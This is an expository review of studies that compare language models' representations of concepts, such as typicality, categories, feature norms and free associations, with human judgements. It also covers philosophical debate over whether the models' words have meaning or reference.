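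Even a person might not score 1 on this test. The human lists include poor members on purpose, such as a bat among the birds and a plaster among the clothes. A model that puts the bat with other mammals loses points, though most people would agree with that grouping. Neither study measured how well people sort the same items without seeing the category names.

The categories form early in training. Shani and colleagues followed OLMo-7B, an open model, through 57 saved versions. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. The best-matching layer also moved from 29 to 23. The researchers interpret this as the model finding a more efficient encoding, but the move alone doesn't show that.

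### Typicality

To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They then correlated the cosines with people's ratings. These are some of the results for input vectors:

| | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
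| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

BERT's correlation of 0.38, highlighted in the paper's text, comes from only 48 items, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. BERT scored lower on both larger sets. Most decoder models (next-word predictors such as GPT and Llama) scored below 0.15.

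Hidden states did no better. At the layer where BERT's clusters best matched human categories, its correlations were −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Bolik and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each category and found that they mostly scattered around zero.

Shani and colleagues suggest that encoder models such as BERT do better because they are trained to represent text, whereas decoders are trained to generate it, and that understanding and generating language may even need different architectures. But RoBERTa, an encoder very similar to BERT, showed no typicality at all. CLIP's text encoder did well, but it was trained to match captions to images, so it differs from Llama in much more than architecture. For category boundaries, though, the researchers compared model families trained on matched data, and encoders still did better.

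A model's vectors could encode typicality without placing typical members closest to the category's name, so weak correlations don't show that the model lacks it. A cosine uses every number in a vector, including numbers unrelated to how bird-like something is. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for bird-likeness and the second for how formal the word is. Let "bird" be (2, 4), "robin" (2, 0) and "penguin" (1, 2). The first number is higher for the robin than for the penguin, as it should be. But the cosine with "bird" is 1 for the penguin and only 0.45 for the robin, because the two numbers for "penguin" are in the same ratio as those for "bird".

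Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring along a particular direction, as Grand and colleagues did for size. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that projecting words' vectors onto scales of meaning gives positions that correlate highly with people's ratings on those scales. The vectors also reproduce links between scales, such as people's tendency to rate soft things as kind. These findings don't establish whether a direction for typicality exists, but if one does, a raw cosine could easily miss it.

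Closeness to the category's other members might also measure typicality better than closeness to the category's name, because typical members tend to share more features with the rest of their category, as they did in the fine-tuned BERT. Shani and colleagues may have tried something like this, since their table captions describe closeness to the centre of a cluster, although their main text describes closeness to the category's name.

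Still, the same cosine measure detected some typicality in Word2Vec and GloVe. Typicality is harder to detect this way in the vectors of newer models, even if the models encode it.

### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues then asked how well people and models trade compression against meaning. Grouping things into categories saves information, because "bird" takes less to specify than "robin", but it also loses the differences between birds. They scored each grouping with

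L = complexity + β × distortion,

where a lower score is better and β, which sets the weight of distortion, was 1. For N items in clusters of sizes n,

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n.

The complexity is the number of bits of information that knowing an item's cluster provides about which item it is. With four items in two equal clusters, log₂ 4 is 2 and the second part is (2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 4 = 1, so the complexity is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If every item has its own cluster, the complexity is 2 bits, and if all four share one cluster, it is 0. The complexity depends only on the cluster sizes, so pairing the robin with the hammer and the sparrow with the saw also gives 1 bit.

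Distortion is the average squared distance between each item's vector and the centre of its cluster. It is low when the members of a cluster lie close together.

The models' k-means clusters had lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The human categories also had higher entropy, another measure of how spread out their members were. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because these support flexible reasoning.

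The formulas suggest a simpler explanation. K-means tries to minimise distortion, which the researchers measured in the model's own vector space. For a given number of clusters, human categories can therefore at best tie with an ideal k-means solution on distortion. This objection to the method does not come from a published critique, and Bolik and colleagues did not repeat the compression test.

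Suppose a model places four items on a line, with a robin at 0, a penguin at 3, a hammer at 4 and a saw at 5. The penguin is much too close to the tools.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: robin and penguin; hammer and saw | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| k-means: robin; penguin, hammer and saw | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

The absurd grouping scores better on both counts. The human categories look inefficient here only because the model misplaced the penguin. If the model had placed it at 1, k-means would have found the human categories and the scores would have been equal. The real gap in L may therefore largely measure how far the model's space differs from people's, which AMI already measured.

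The complexity term may also favour the models. For a given number of clusters, complexity is highest when they are equal in size. Rosch's 1975 data has 552 items in ten categories, and if they are spread about evenly, the human score is close to the maximum of 3.3 bits. But Rosch chose how many items to test in each category, so this is weak evidence of how people organise concepts. In a separate comparison of 13 instruction-tuned models, L was between 1.3 and 2.5. Those scores are possible only with fewer than ten clusters or very uneven ones, and lumping most items together is hardly a sign of efficient concepts.

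In that comparison, L was also not significantly correlated with scores on the knowledge test MMLU (r = −0.20). Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that compression differs from capability. It could equally mean that L doesn't capture much about a model's concepts. For example, halving every number in a model's vectors would cut distortion to a quarter without changing which items have the most similar vectors.

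A fairer comparison would score the groupings in a space based on human judgements. This is possible for colour, because distances in CIELAB, a standard colour space, roughly match the differences people see. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) measured complexity as the information a colour word carries about the colour the speaker has in mind, and accuracy as how much of it a listener can recover. By these measures, the colour vocabularies of many human languages are close to the best possible trade-off between the two. They cite similar results for household objects and pronouns.

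When asked to name 330 colours, many of the 39 models tested used simpler naming systems than English speakers do. Larger, instruction-tuned models usually came closer to both English and the theoretical optimum for efficiency. A simpler system isn't automatically more efficient, because it may lose distinctions that a listener needs.

A second experiment gives some support to the idea that models tend towards compression. Models learned invented colour words from a few examples, labelled all the colours, and passed some of their labels on as examples for the next round. The labelling systems started out random and became more efficient over the rounds, as they do when people do the same task. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of simple and complex systems that people arrive at, while the other models settled on simple ones. This suggests that many models tend to form coarse categories,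 at least for colour, but the experiment contradicts the claim that human categories are inefficient.

### Neurons that respond to a concept

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for individual neurons that respond to a concept, rather than studying vectors for single words. A neuron is one unit inside the network, and its activation is a single number. For "cat", they used 400 sentences about cats and 1,000 about other things, all written by another language model. They counted a neuron as an "expert" on cats if its activation separated the two sets well enough.

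The separation score, average precision, is 1 if every sentence about cats activates the neuron more than every sentence that isn't. A neuron with random activations would score about 0.29, the share of sentences that are about cats. The threshold for counting a neuron as an expert was 0.5. The similarity of two concepts was the number of experts they shared, divided by the number of neurons that were experts on at least one of them. If "cat" had 80 experts, "dog" had 70 and they shared 50, their similarity would be 50/100, or 0.5.

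The researchers compared these similarities with human ratings of 1,000 word pairs, using three Pythia models, a family of open models released for research.

| | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 0.70 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.77 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.79 |
| Best result for single-word vectors | 0.25 |
| Agreement between people | 0.84 |

The abstract of the conference version of *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* describes the match as equal to the agreement between people, but the figures for Pythia are slightly lower.

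The expert neurons also reflected categories. Of the neurons that were experts on all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts on "animal". The overlap with "animal" was 0.6% for four random concepts and 8% for four concepts from one random category. For sports, the overlap was as high as 76%.

These results are impressive for such small models, but the comparison with single-word vectors is unfair. The experts came from hundreds of sentences per concept, while each vector came from one word without context. The vectors were also read from the last layer, whose output is used to predict the next word. Even FastText's static vectors have reached about 0.75 on ratings of how related words are, so the 0.25 mostly reflects a poor way of getting vectors from Pythia.

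The sentences may also have supplied some of the similarity. Texts about either cats or dogs are likely to mention fur, owners and vets. A neuron that responds to pets in general could count as an expert on both animals, even if the model had no separate representation of either. The researchers could have checked how well the words in the sentences alone predict the human ratings. They acknowledge that their test may be too easy, since a model with 70 million weights did nearly as well as one with 12 billion.

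### Comparing models with WikiData

*Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared the vectors of 21 models with WikiData, a database of facts, instead of human ratings. WikiData stores links between things, such as which country a city is in. The comparison used three maps that algorithms had made from these links, in which connected things tend to lie close together.

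Researchers used 16,000 of 20,000 common English words to fit a model's vectors to the map with Procrustes analysis. They then applied the same transformation to the other 4,000 words and checked whether each landed near its correct place. For the best model, OpenAI's embedding model ada-002, the correct entry was among the 50 nearest for 65% of words, compared with about 1% for guessing.

The kind of model mattered more than its size, as in the comparison with human categories. Larger models usually did better within each family, but BERT, with 110 million weights, scored 51%, while a Pythia model with 6.9 billion scored 24%. Words with one meaning fitted better than words with four or more (81% against 68% for ada-002).

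Christiansen and colleagues say that their results settle whether language models understand language in a non-trivial sense. The title of the conference version claims only that models *partially converge toward human-like concept organization*. WikiData records facts that people have collected, not how a person organises concepts. It has no typicality ratings, and landing among the 50 nearest of 4,000 words requires only a roughly correct position. A model could place "robin" correctly by this standard while representing every bird as equally typical.

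### Why the measurement changes the answer

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All three found that models group related things together. Only Shani and colleagues tested typicality, and their models did worst on that test. The neuron study's 0.79 and Llama's 0.16 for typicality measure different things, so the gap between them can't show that neurons hold human-like concepts and vectors don't.

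Studies also differ in how much fitting or selection they do before looking for a match. A raw cosine treats every number in a vector as equally relevant. The WikiData study used 16,000 words to work out how a model's space lines up with the map, and the neuron study picked out the few units that respond to each concept. These steps can reveal structure that a raw cosine misses, but they also make a match easier to find.

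How the target is built can matter just as much. Two of the three WikiData maps differed only in the algorithm used to build them from the same data, yet ada-002 scored 65% on one and 48% on the other. A low score on a single measure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

Bolik and colleagues also measured overlap, but between the components that sparse autoencoders find in hidden states. Two words counted as similar if they activated many of the same components. This measure was usually slightly worse than plain cosines at recovering categories, and it reflected typicality no better. So counting shared units doesn't by itself reveal human-like structure. The neuron study may have done better because it used hundreds of sentences per concept, while Bolik and colleagues used one.

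In their other experiment, putting adjectives before a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the components that had been active for the noun alone. If components worked like a feature list, "yellow shovel" would keep those for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Many of the components that switched off had been active in earlier layers, so the model had not necessarily lost the information. But a list of active components taken from one sentence partly depends on that sentence, so comparing two such lists may reveal little about what the model treats as lasting features of a shovel.

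## Why the studies disagree

The table lists the main experiments. The human baseline is the best available estimate of how well people, or data from people, score on the same measure. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Model | Concepts | Task or method | Measure | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and Richie | BERT, fine-tuned | Concepts kept out of training | True or false sentences | Accuracy (chance 50%) | – | 86% |
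| Hansen and Hebart | GPT-3 | 317 objects | Feature listing | Correlation with similarity judgements | 0.63 (CSLB lists) | 0.62 |
| Suresh and colleagues | GPT-3 | 30 tools and reptiles | Features, triplets, ratings | Variation shared between tasks | 72–96% | 72% for features and triplets, less than half with ratings |
| Du and colleagues | Language and multimodal models | 1,854 objects | Odd one out | Dimensions behind the choices | – | Similar to people's |
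| E and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | THINGS photographs | Odd one out | Accuracy (chance 33%) | 69% | 52–55% with reasoning |
| Studdiford and colleagues | 77 open models | 128 objects | Triplets | Procrustes R² | – | 0.03–0.49 |
| Linhardt and colleagues | 32 open models | 2,539 word triplets | Vectors and written answers | Agreement with the majority | 82% | Up to 82% and 83% |
| Marjieh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 25 tones | Pairwise rating | Correlation | 0.95 | 0.92 |
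| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 4,442 words | Rating of single words | Rank correlation | Differs by property | 0.93 for valence, 0.58 for foot and leg |
| Ningyu Xu and colleagues | LLaMA3-70B | 1,854 objects | Vectors from a naming task | Odd-one-out accuracy | 68% | 52% |
| Shani and colleagues | Over 40 models | 1,049 category members | Word vectors | Correlation with typicality | – | Mostly below 0.15 for next-word predictors |
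| Fedzechkina and colleagues | Pythia, 12 billion weights | 1,000 word pairs | Shared expert neurons | Correlation | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Ogg and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 67 words | Pairwise rating | Rank correlation | About 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | 21 models, including GPT-5.4 | 119 concrete words | Feature listing | Correlation of feature types | 0.92 | 0.36–0.53 |

Agreement between models and people ranges from almost none to nearly as much as people have with each other. Few of the results contradict each other directly, because no two rows of the table have the same model, concepts and measure.

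### Broad categories make a match easy

Suppose people and a model rate the similarity of three birds and three tools from 1 to 7.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| robin, sparrow | 7 | 6 |
| robin, penguin | 5 | 7 |
| sparrow, penguin | 5 | 5 |
| axe, saw | 7 | 6 |
| axe, hammer | 5 | 7 |
| saw, hammer | 5 | 5 |
| each of the nine pairs of a bird and a tool | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is 0.95 over all 15 pairs but exactly 0 over the six pairs within a category. The model rates a robin as more similar to a penguin than to a sparrow, but this mistake hardly affects the overall correlation because nearly all the variation in similarity comes from whether a pair shares a category. A rank correlation has the same problem (0.94).

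Simon De Deyne, who also worked on the Leuven norms, has made this complaint about the standard tests of similarity. De Deyne (2024), in *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models*, therefore tested GPT-4 separately on very close and very distant words. Groups of 40 people had picked the most related pair from three words, which were either members of one category or random words such as "hyena", "radish" and "somersault". GPT-4 rated each pair from 0 to 20. These are the correlations with people's preferences, next to earlier results for static word vectors:

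| | Static vectors | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete words from one category | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Abstract words from one category | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Random words | 0.52 | 0.84 |

So broad categories can't explain all of GPT-4's success. But De Deyne also cites a 2024 study by Han and colleagues in which GPT-4 rated pairs within single categories. Its ratings correlated with people's at between 0.38 and 0.60 for most categories, including birds and tools, and above 0.60 for only three. The triads are probably easier, since the model only has to order three pairs correctly, whereas Han's test compared all the pairs in a category.

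The set of thirty tools and reptiles is the clearest case of inflation in the table. GPT-3's triplet choices explained 80% of the variation in people's choices, yet Suresh and colleagues write that the structure within each group "looks very different". In Studdiford and colleagues' data, models matched people better on typical members of a category than on atypical ones, as one would expect if models place things largely by category. Newer models seem to capture finer distinctions. GPT-5-mini's ratings matched people's better within categories (0.86) than overall, although one of those categories was as broad as "animals".

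### Answers, vectors and fine-tuned outputs

A model's vectors can match people well even if its answers are useless. The most extreme example is OpenELM, a family of small open models from Apple. The vectors of the version with 450 million weights and no instruction tuning agreed with the human majority on 82% of Linhardt and colleagues' triplets, as often as the average person did. The instruction-tuned version wrote no valid answers.

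The same experiment helps answer whether instruction tuning changes a model's concepts or only its answers, which Studdiford and colleagues' results left open. Tuning raised the agreement of the vectors themselves from 66% to 79% in the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 and from 59% to 78% in Minitron-4B, but made almost no difference in Llama 3.1 (81% and 82%). So tuning does more than improve answers in some model families, though how much more is uncertain because raw cosine similarity may miss structure that the untuned vectors already contained.

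Some apparent contradictions come from differences in how the researchers tested the models. Bhatia and Richie's BERT predicted typicality after they fine-tuned it on human answers that contained information about typicality. Shani and colleagues used raw cosines between vectors, which mostly didn't predict it. Similarly, GPT-3 did well at rating tones and badly at rating tools, but only the prompts about tones included human ratings as examples.

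De Deyne also compared prompts that showed GPT-4 three words at once with prompts that showed one pair at a time. GPT-4 predicted people's preferences about equally well with both, which suggests that it is more consistent than GPT-3. But this is a weak test because both prompts asked for ratings from 0 to 20.

### Which findings hold for newer models

| Finding | First tested on | Models of 2025 and 2026 |
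|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings match people's poorly | GPT-3 | No longer true of most models that Ogg and colleagues tested |
| Answers disagree across three tasks | GPT-3 | No study in the table repeats all three tasks |
| Feature lists predict similarity as well as human lists | GPT-3 | Not repeated in the table, but the kinds of features still differ from people's |
| Ratings match people's least well on movement | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Still true of self-motion, while the best models do well on the senses |
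| Word vectors reflect categories but hardly any typicality | Over 40 models | Repeated by Bolik and colleagues on models including Gemma 3 |

The best-known negative result, GPT-3's lack of coherence, is one of the most out of date. But newer models don't always match people better. GPT-5.4 scored below some much weaker open models on Studdiford and colleagues' triplets. Results about vectors are harder to update than results about answers, because researchers outside the companies can't read the vectors of most of the strongest models.

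### Norms in the training data

Anyone can download the McRae norms, the THINGS choices and many published word ratings, so a model's training text may include them. A model could then score well by recalling people's answers about turtles instead of inferring them from what it has learned about turtles.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether 21 models had already learned four widely used psychological questionnaires from their training data. The models had substantial knowledge of the questions, how the answers are scored, and which answers produce a given score. Experiments on concepts may have the same problem, but a feature norm is probably much harder to memorise because it is a table of thousands of counts.

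Researchers could run a similar test for feature norms by asking a model how many people listed each feature. Most people know that a turtle has a shell, but only someone who had seen the CSLB data would know that 23 of 30 people listed that feature.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends using fully open models, or testing models against data very unlikely to be in their training sets, ideally ratings the researchers collected themselves, as Marjieh and colleagues did for pitch.

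Testing on new data doesn't rule out every kind of memorisation. GPT-3's features matched similarity ratings from 2023 as well as they matched the Leuven table from 2008 (89% for both), and the 2023 ratings came too late to be in its training data. But people's own features explain 84% of the variation in the 2023 ratings, so a model that had memorised the Leuven table would also have done well on them.

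Memorisation is a more serious worry for some results than for others. BERT was first trained on books and Wikipedia, which are unlikely to include feature norms, though Bhatia and Richie then trained it on such norms. GPT-4o-mini's original ratings for vision were almost unrelated to people's, so it can't have been reproducing memorised human ratings. High scores on old, public ratings, such as GPT-4's 0.93 for valence, are the hardest to interpret because the model may have seen those ratings in training.

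### Average people and individual people

Human data are usually averages over many people, whereas a single model tends to give similar answers each time. The difference is clear in free association, where people see a cue word and write the first words that come to mind. The largest English collection, Small World of Words, has answers from 100 people for each of about 12,000 cues.

In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave 490 of these cues to three open models, 100 times each. For each answer, they calculated how many standard deviations its frequency among people was above the average frequency of human answers to that cue.

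| | Different first answers per cue | How common the answers are among people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 1.4 | 2.56 |

For the cue "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", but Qwen gave that answer all 100 times, so its answers resembled those of one very typical person. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less probable words more likely, made the models' answers more varied. At the highest temperature, Qwen still gave only 2.6 different answers per cue. Mistral gave 33.8, nearly as many as people, but the measure of how common its answers were fell from 1.50 to 0.63, so much of the extra variety came from answers that few people give.

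Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models are more uniform, but three models from three companies can't establish that. The models' order also changes between datasets. In a similar dataset by Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, Llama gave about 105,000 different answers in total and Mistral only 41,000, compared with 117,000 for people. That paper doesn't report the sampling temperature, and its totals include nonsensical answers.

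A model can also be closer to individual people than they are to each other. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) reported this for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 22 of 25 concepts related to sensitive topics such as violence, discrimination and mental health. The model gave three associations for each concept, 20 times. Durstewitz put each set of three into a standard sentence, converted the sentence into a vector and compared it with vectors made in the same way from people's answers. The model was further from people than they were from each other only for "suicide", and there was no significant difference for "gender" and "addiction".

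This doesn't mean that the model understands people better than they understand each other, because any answer near the middle is closer to people's answers, on average, than those answers are to each other. If three people's answers lie at 0, 4 and 8 on a line, the distances between them are 4, 4 and 8, which average 5.3. A model that answers 4 is at distances of 4, 0 and 4 from them, which average 2.7. People's answers were in fact about 3.4 times as variable as Gemini's. Durstewitz suggests that training on human preferences may pull models towards the average.

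A model can also look better or worse than people depending on whether it is compared with individuals or with group averages, and both comparisons are legitimate. In Ogg and colleagues' data, one person's ratings should correlate at about 0.67 with the average of eight others, while the averages of two groups of eight should correlate at about 0.89. GPT-5-mini's correlation of 0.78 is higher than a typical person's but lower than a second group's.

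A model can also match the average human answer without capturing where people disagree. In Linhardt and colleagues' triplets, how strongly a model's vectors favoured an option correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how many people chose it.

Narrow answers can also lose information. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built networks by linking words about personality, stereotypes and morality to their associations. Human and model networks shared fewer than half of their words. People's associations were also better than those of any of the three models at predicting separate ratings of how pleasant, exciting and concrete words are. For emotional words, Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, found moderate overlap between people's and models' associations. The models' associations were more predictable and tended to amplify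 the emotion of the cue.

### Similarity of meaning and association

The relation people notice first between two words may also differ from the one a model's vectors reflect most strongly. When Linhardt and colleagues compared "cat" with "rat" and "meow", most people judged the associated word, "meow", to be closer in meaning, but in every model without instruction tuning, the vector for "cat" was closer to that of the similar word, "rat". This is only one of 2,539 triplets, but an earlier study of GPT-3 reported a similar tendency across thousands of word pairs.

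*Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation...* (Digutsch and Kosinski, 2023) compared 768 students' response times in a semantic priming task with the cosine similarities between GPT-3's word vectors. Semantic priming is people's tendency to recognise a word faster after a related one, such as "lime" after "lemon" rather than after "dog". The cosine similarities were high for synonyms, opposites and members of the same category, and low for words that merely form phrases, such as "mountain" and "top". People's response times depended much less on the type of relation. The gap in similarity between words related in meaning and words that are merely associated was larger in newer models.

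This is fairly weak evidence of a difference between GPT-3 and people. The main vectors came from a version that OpenAI had designed to capture similarity, which may explain the preference for similarity. The response times are also a poor guide to association, because Digutsch and Kosinski used the speed of each response without comparing it with the response to the same word after an unrelated one. People were slow to recognise "extrovert" after both "introvert" and "outgoing", and "characteristic" after both "quality" and "trait". Some of the largest differences between people and GPT-3 may therefore come from long or uncommon words. The researchers themselves warn that the difference could be an artefact of how they measured people and GPT-3.

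The later free-association norms show much less difference between people and models in priming. Abramski and colleagues built separate networks for people, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, linking each cue word to the answers it received. They then simulated priming by activating one word and letting the activation spread along the links. In every network, a target such as "nurse" received more activation from "doctor" than from "doctrine". The activation predicted people's response times about equally well in the human network (a correlation of −0.63) and the model networks (−0.61 to −0.66).

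But the model networks lacked between 69% and 84% of the links in the human network, even among words they shared with it. They could still do so well because the test had only 50 targets and, as with birds and tools, mostly required a broad distinction, here between related and unrelated words. The experiment also didn't compare meaning with association, so it doesn't show whether models favour one over the other.

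De Deyne compared similarity and relatedness by asking GPT-4 for separate ratings of each. The relatedness prompt included "dog" and "bone" as an example of fairly related words, with a rating of 13 out of 20, and the similarity prompt included them as an example of dissimilar words, with a rating of 2. The similarity ratings explained more of people's choices when the words were concrete and from one category, and the relatedness ratings explained more when the words were random. GPT-4 could therefore use either relation when the prompt made clear which one to rate, whereas the cosine between two vectors gives a single number for both.

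## Whether a match with human concepts amounts to conceptual knowledge

People disagree about what it takes to have a concept, so even a close match between a model's answers and human answers doesn't settle whether the model has the concept of a penguin. Feature lists and similarity judgements can test some of the proposed requirements but not others.

### What having a concept might require

On one view, a person has the concept of a dog if they can tell dogs from other things and draw sensible conclusions from the fact that something is a dog. *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2021) gives the example of a woman who says she can't go to a reception because of Fred, her dog. Her listener works out that Fred needs feeding and letting out, though she mentioned neither. Feature verification tests simple conclusions, such as that a dog has fur, but not whether someone can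 combine them in a new situation. Grouping the word "dog" with "wolf" doesn't test whether a model can recognise a dog.

On the conceptual-role view, what matters is a concept's relations to other concepts, and similarity judgements measure some of them.

A stricter requirement is that the concept of a dog must be connected to dogs. Lake and Murphy note that most philosophers and linguists treat meaning as a relation between words and the world. In the simplest version, "dog" means the set of all dogs, so its meaning would change almost completely every thirty years, because hardly any dogs live that long. Lake and Murphy prefer the view that a word points to a concept, which perception and action connect to the world.

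Even if a model matched people perfectly on every feature-listing and similarity task, that would not show that its words refer to the same things as ours. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) retells the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both would have listed the same features for "water" and rated it as equally similar to milk, yet the word referred to a different liquid on each planet.

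Having a concept may also be a matter of degree, as *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues. A model could then have more of the concept of a penguin than a toddler does and less than a zookeeper does, and there might be no yes-or-no answer to whether it has the concept.

### The argument from conceptual role

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that language models already share some of what gives human concepts their meaning. For example, a postage stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter to get the letter delivered, so the concept depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery. Physical features don't settle what counts as a stamp, since stamps could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online. When credit cards became a new way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps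 with them. Text contains a great deal of information about such relations, and a model that has learned them has learned part of what a stamp is.

If this is right, a match in similarity structure is evidence of shared meaning, because concepts with similar roles should be similar to each other. But a similarity rating leaves out most of a concept's role. Piantadosi and Hill also mention the equation force = mass × acceleration, which contains much of what we know about all three terms. A model could rate force and mass as very similar without encoding the fact that doubling the mass doubles the force needed for the same acceleration. Feature verification comes closer, because "is used for cutting" specifies how two things are related, not only how strongly.

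Some categories barely depend on similarity. In an example that Piantadosi and Hill take from Murphy and Douglas Medin, prime numbers and apples make a senseless category until we learn about Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. Then they make sense as things to talk about with her.

Success with new concepts and features supports the view that models have conceptual knowledge, because it is hard to explain as recall of human answers. Bhatia and Richie's BERT did well on concepts and features absent from its fine-tuning data, and in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, LLaMA3-70B could name most objects from reworded definitions. The models may have recalled facts from their training text, but that doesn't rule out knowledge. Most people know that polar bears live in the Arctic only because they read or heard it. Recall would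 count against conceptual knowledge only if a model could repeat a fact but not use it.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that accounts of meaning based on inference also require some interaction with the world, so that seeing a cat can lead someone to say "cat" and hearing the word can lead them to act. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts but not others. They don't claim that language models capture human concepts perfectly.

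### The same similarities for different things

Similarity structure doesn't determine what the concepts are about. Here is the earlier table of robin, penguin and hammer, with new labels and the same numbers.

| | has wheels | has an engine | has a seat | has roots | has leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bicycle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cosine of car and bicycle is 0.82, the same as for robin and penguin, and the other two cosines are still 0. If a model has three concepts with these similarities, we can't tell from the similarities alone whether the concepts are about birds and tools or about vehicles and trees.

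Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, extends this argument to whole languages. Nissani imagines two communities in very different worlds that share no concepts but have the same number of them. Words are arbitrary, so both communities could use the same vocabulary. Nissani argues that the probability of each word in each context could also be the same. Training a model on text from one community would then give it no information about which world the words described. Nissani concludes that language models can't understand what they write.

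The step about probabilities is the weakest. Nissani defends it with the principle that whatever exists is possible. But if one community has certain word probabilities, that shows only that those probabilities are possible, not that people with entirely different concepts could have them too.

As a structure grows, fewer sets of real things fit it. With only three items, the robin and the penguin can swap places, because each has a similarity of 0 with the hammer. If we add a sparrow, whose row is the same as the robin's, the penguin becomes the only bird unlike the other two, so it can't swap with either. A whole language has far more relations than this.

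Experiments suggest that structure can narrow down content a good deal. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study by Schnaus and colleagues that matched the vectors of language models to those of vision models without any labelled examples, by looking for the pairing of words and images that made the two similarity structures agree best. In the best cases, the method paired all ten categories correctly, out of about 3.6 million possible pairings. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a classifier built this way was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

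Such matching shows that the relations among words contain a lot of information about which things the words fit. But it requires images, so it doesn't show that a text-only model's concepts are about anything by themselves. Nissani's argument also doesn't apply directly to models trained on both images and text, because their training data already links many words to pictures.

### Concepts borrowed from human text

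An encyclopedia contains much of what people know about penguins, but it doesn't have the concept of a penguin. Language models learn from text that people wrote using their own concepts, so perhaps the models reflect those concepts without having them.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that models can learn concepts from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Predicting the text well may therefore require recovering some of those concepts. Similarly, people can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. Piantadosi and Hill also cite AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often arranges parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions. These examples show that a model can infer something hidden from its effects, but they don't show that language models have recovered human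 concepts.

People also get many of their concepts from others. Lake and Murphy describe a child who calls a goat a cow and begins to form the concept of a goat when a parent corrects the mistake. Unlike the encyclopedia, the child can apply the concept to the next animal. A language model that can name a thing from a new description is more like the child in this respect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also found that altering Llama-3.1-70B's internal representations of concepts changed the words it produced, so those representations affect what it writes.

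The objection is stronger against the idea that models and people agree because both have discovered how the world is really organised. Ramidi and Scharp reject that idea. People produced or selected the data for all these models, so the shared structure might reflect human brains or conditions on Earth.

A better test would use concepts that no existing text describes. Researchers could invent an animal, describe a few of its habits to a model, and check whether the model's answers about the animal's other features, its similarity to known animals and its likely behaviour are consistent with each other.

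### Whether a model's words refer to anything

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed the "octopus test", the best-known argument that a model trained only on text can't learn meanings. As Piantadosi and Hill retell it, an octopus listens in on a conversation between two people on land until it can use their words correctly. But it has never seen a coconut, so it couldn't pick one out. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) makes a similar point about the vectors inside a model, which don't seem to be connected to anything in the world.

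Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning doesn't require reference, since people understand "justice" and can imagine an aphid-sized accordion, which doesn't exist. This reply works less well for the robins and hammers in these experiments, because being able to pick out a hammer seems to be a large part of knowing what a hammer is.

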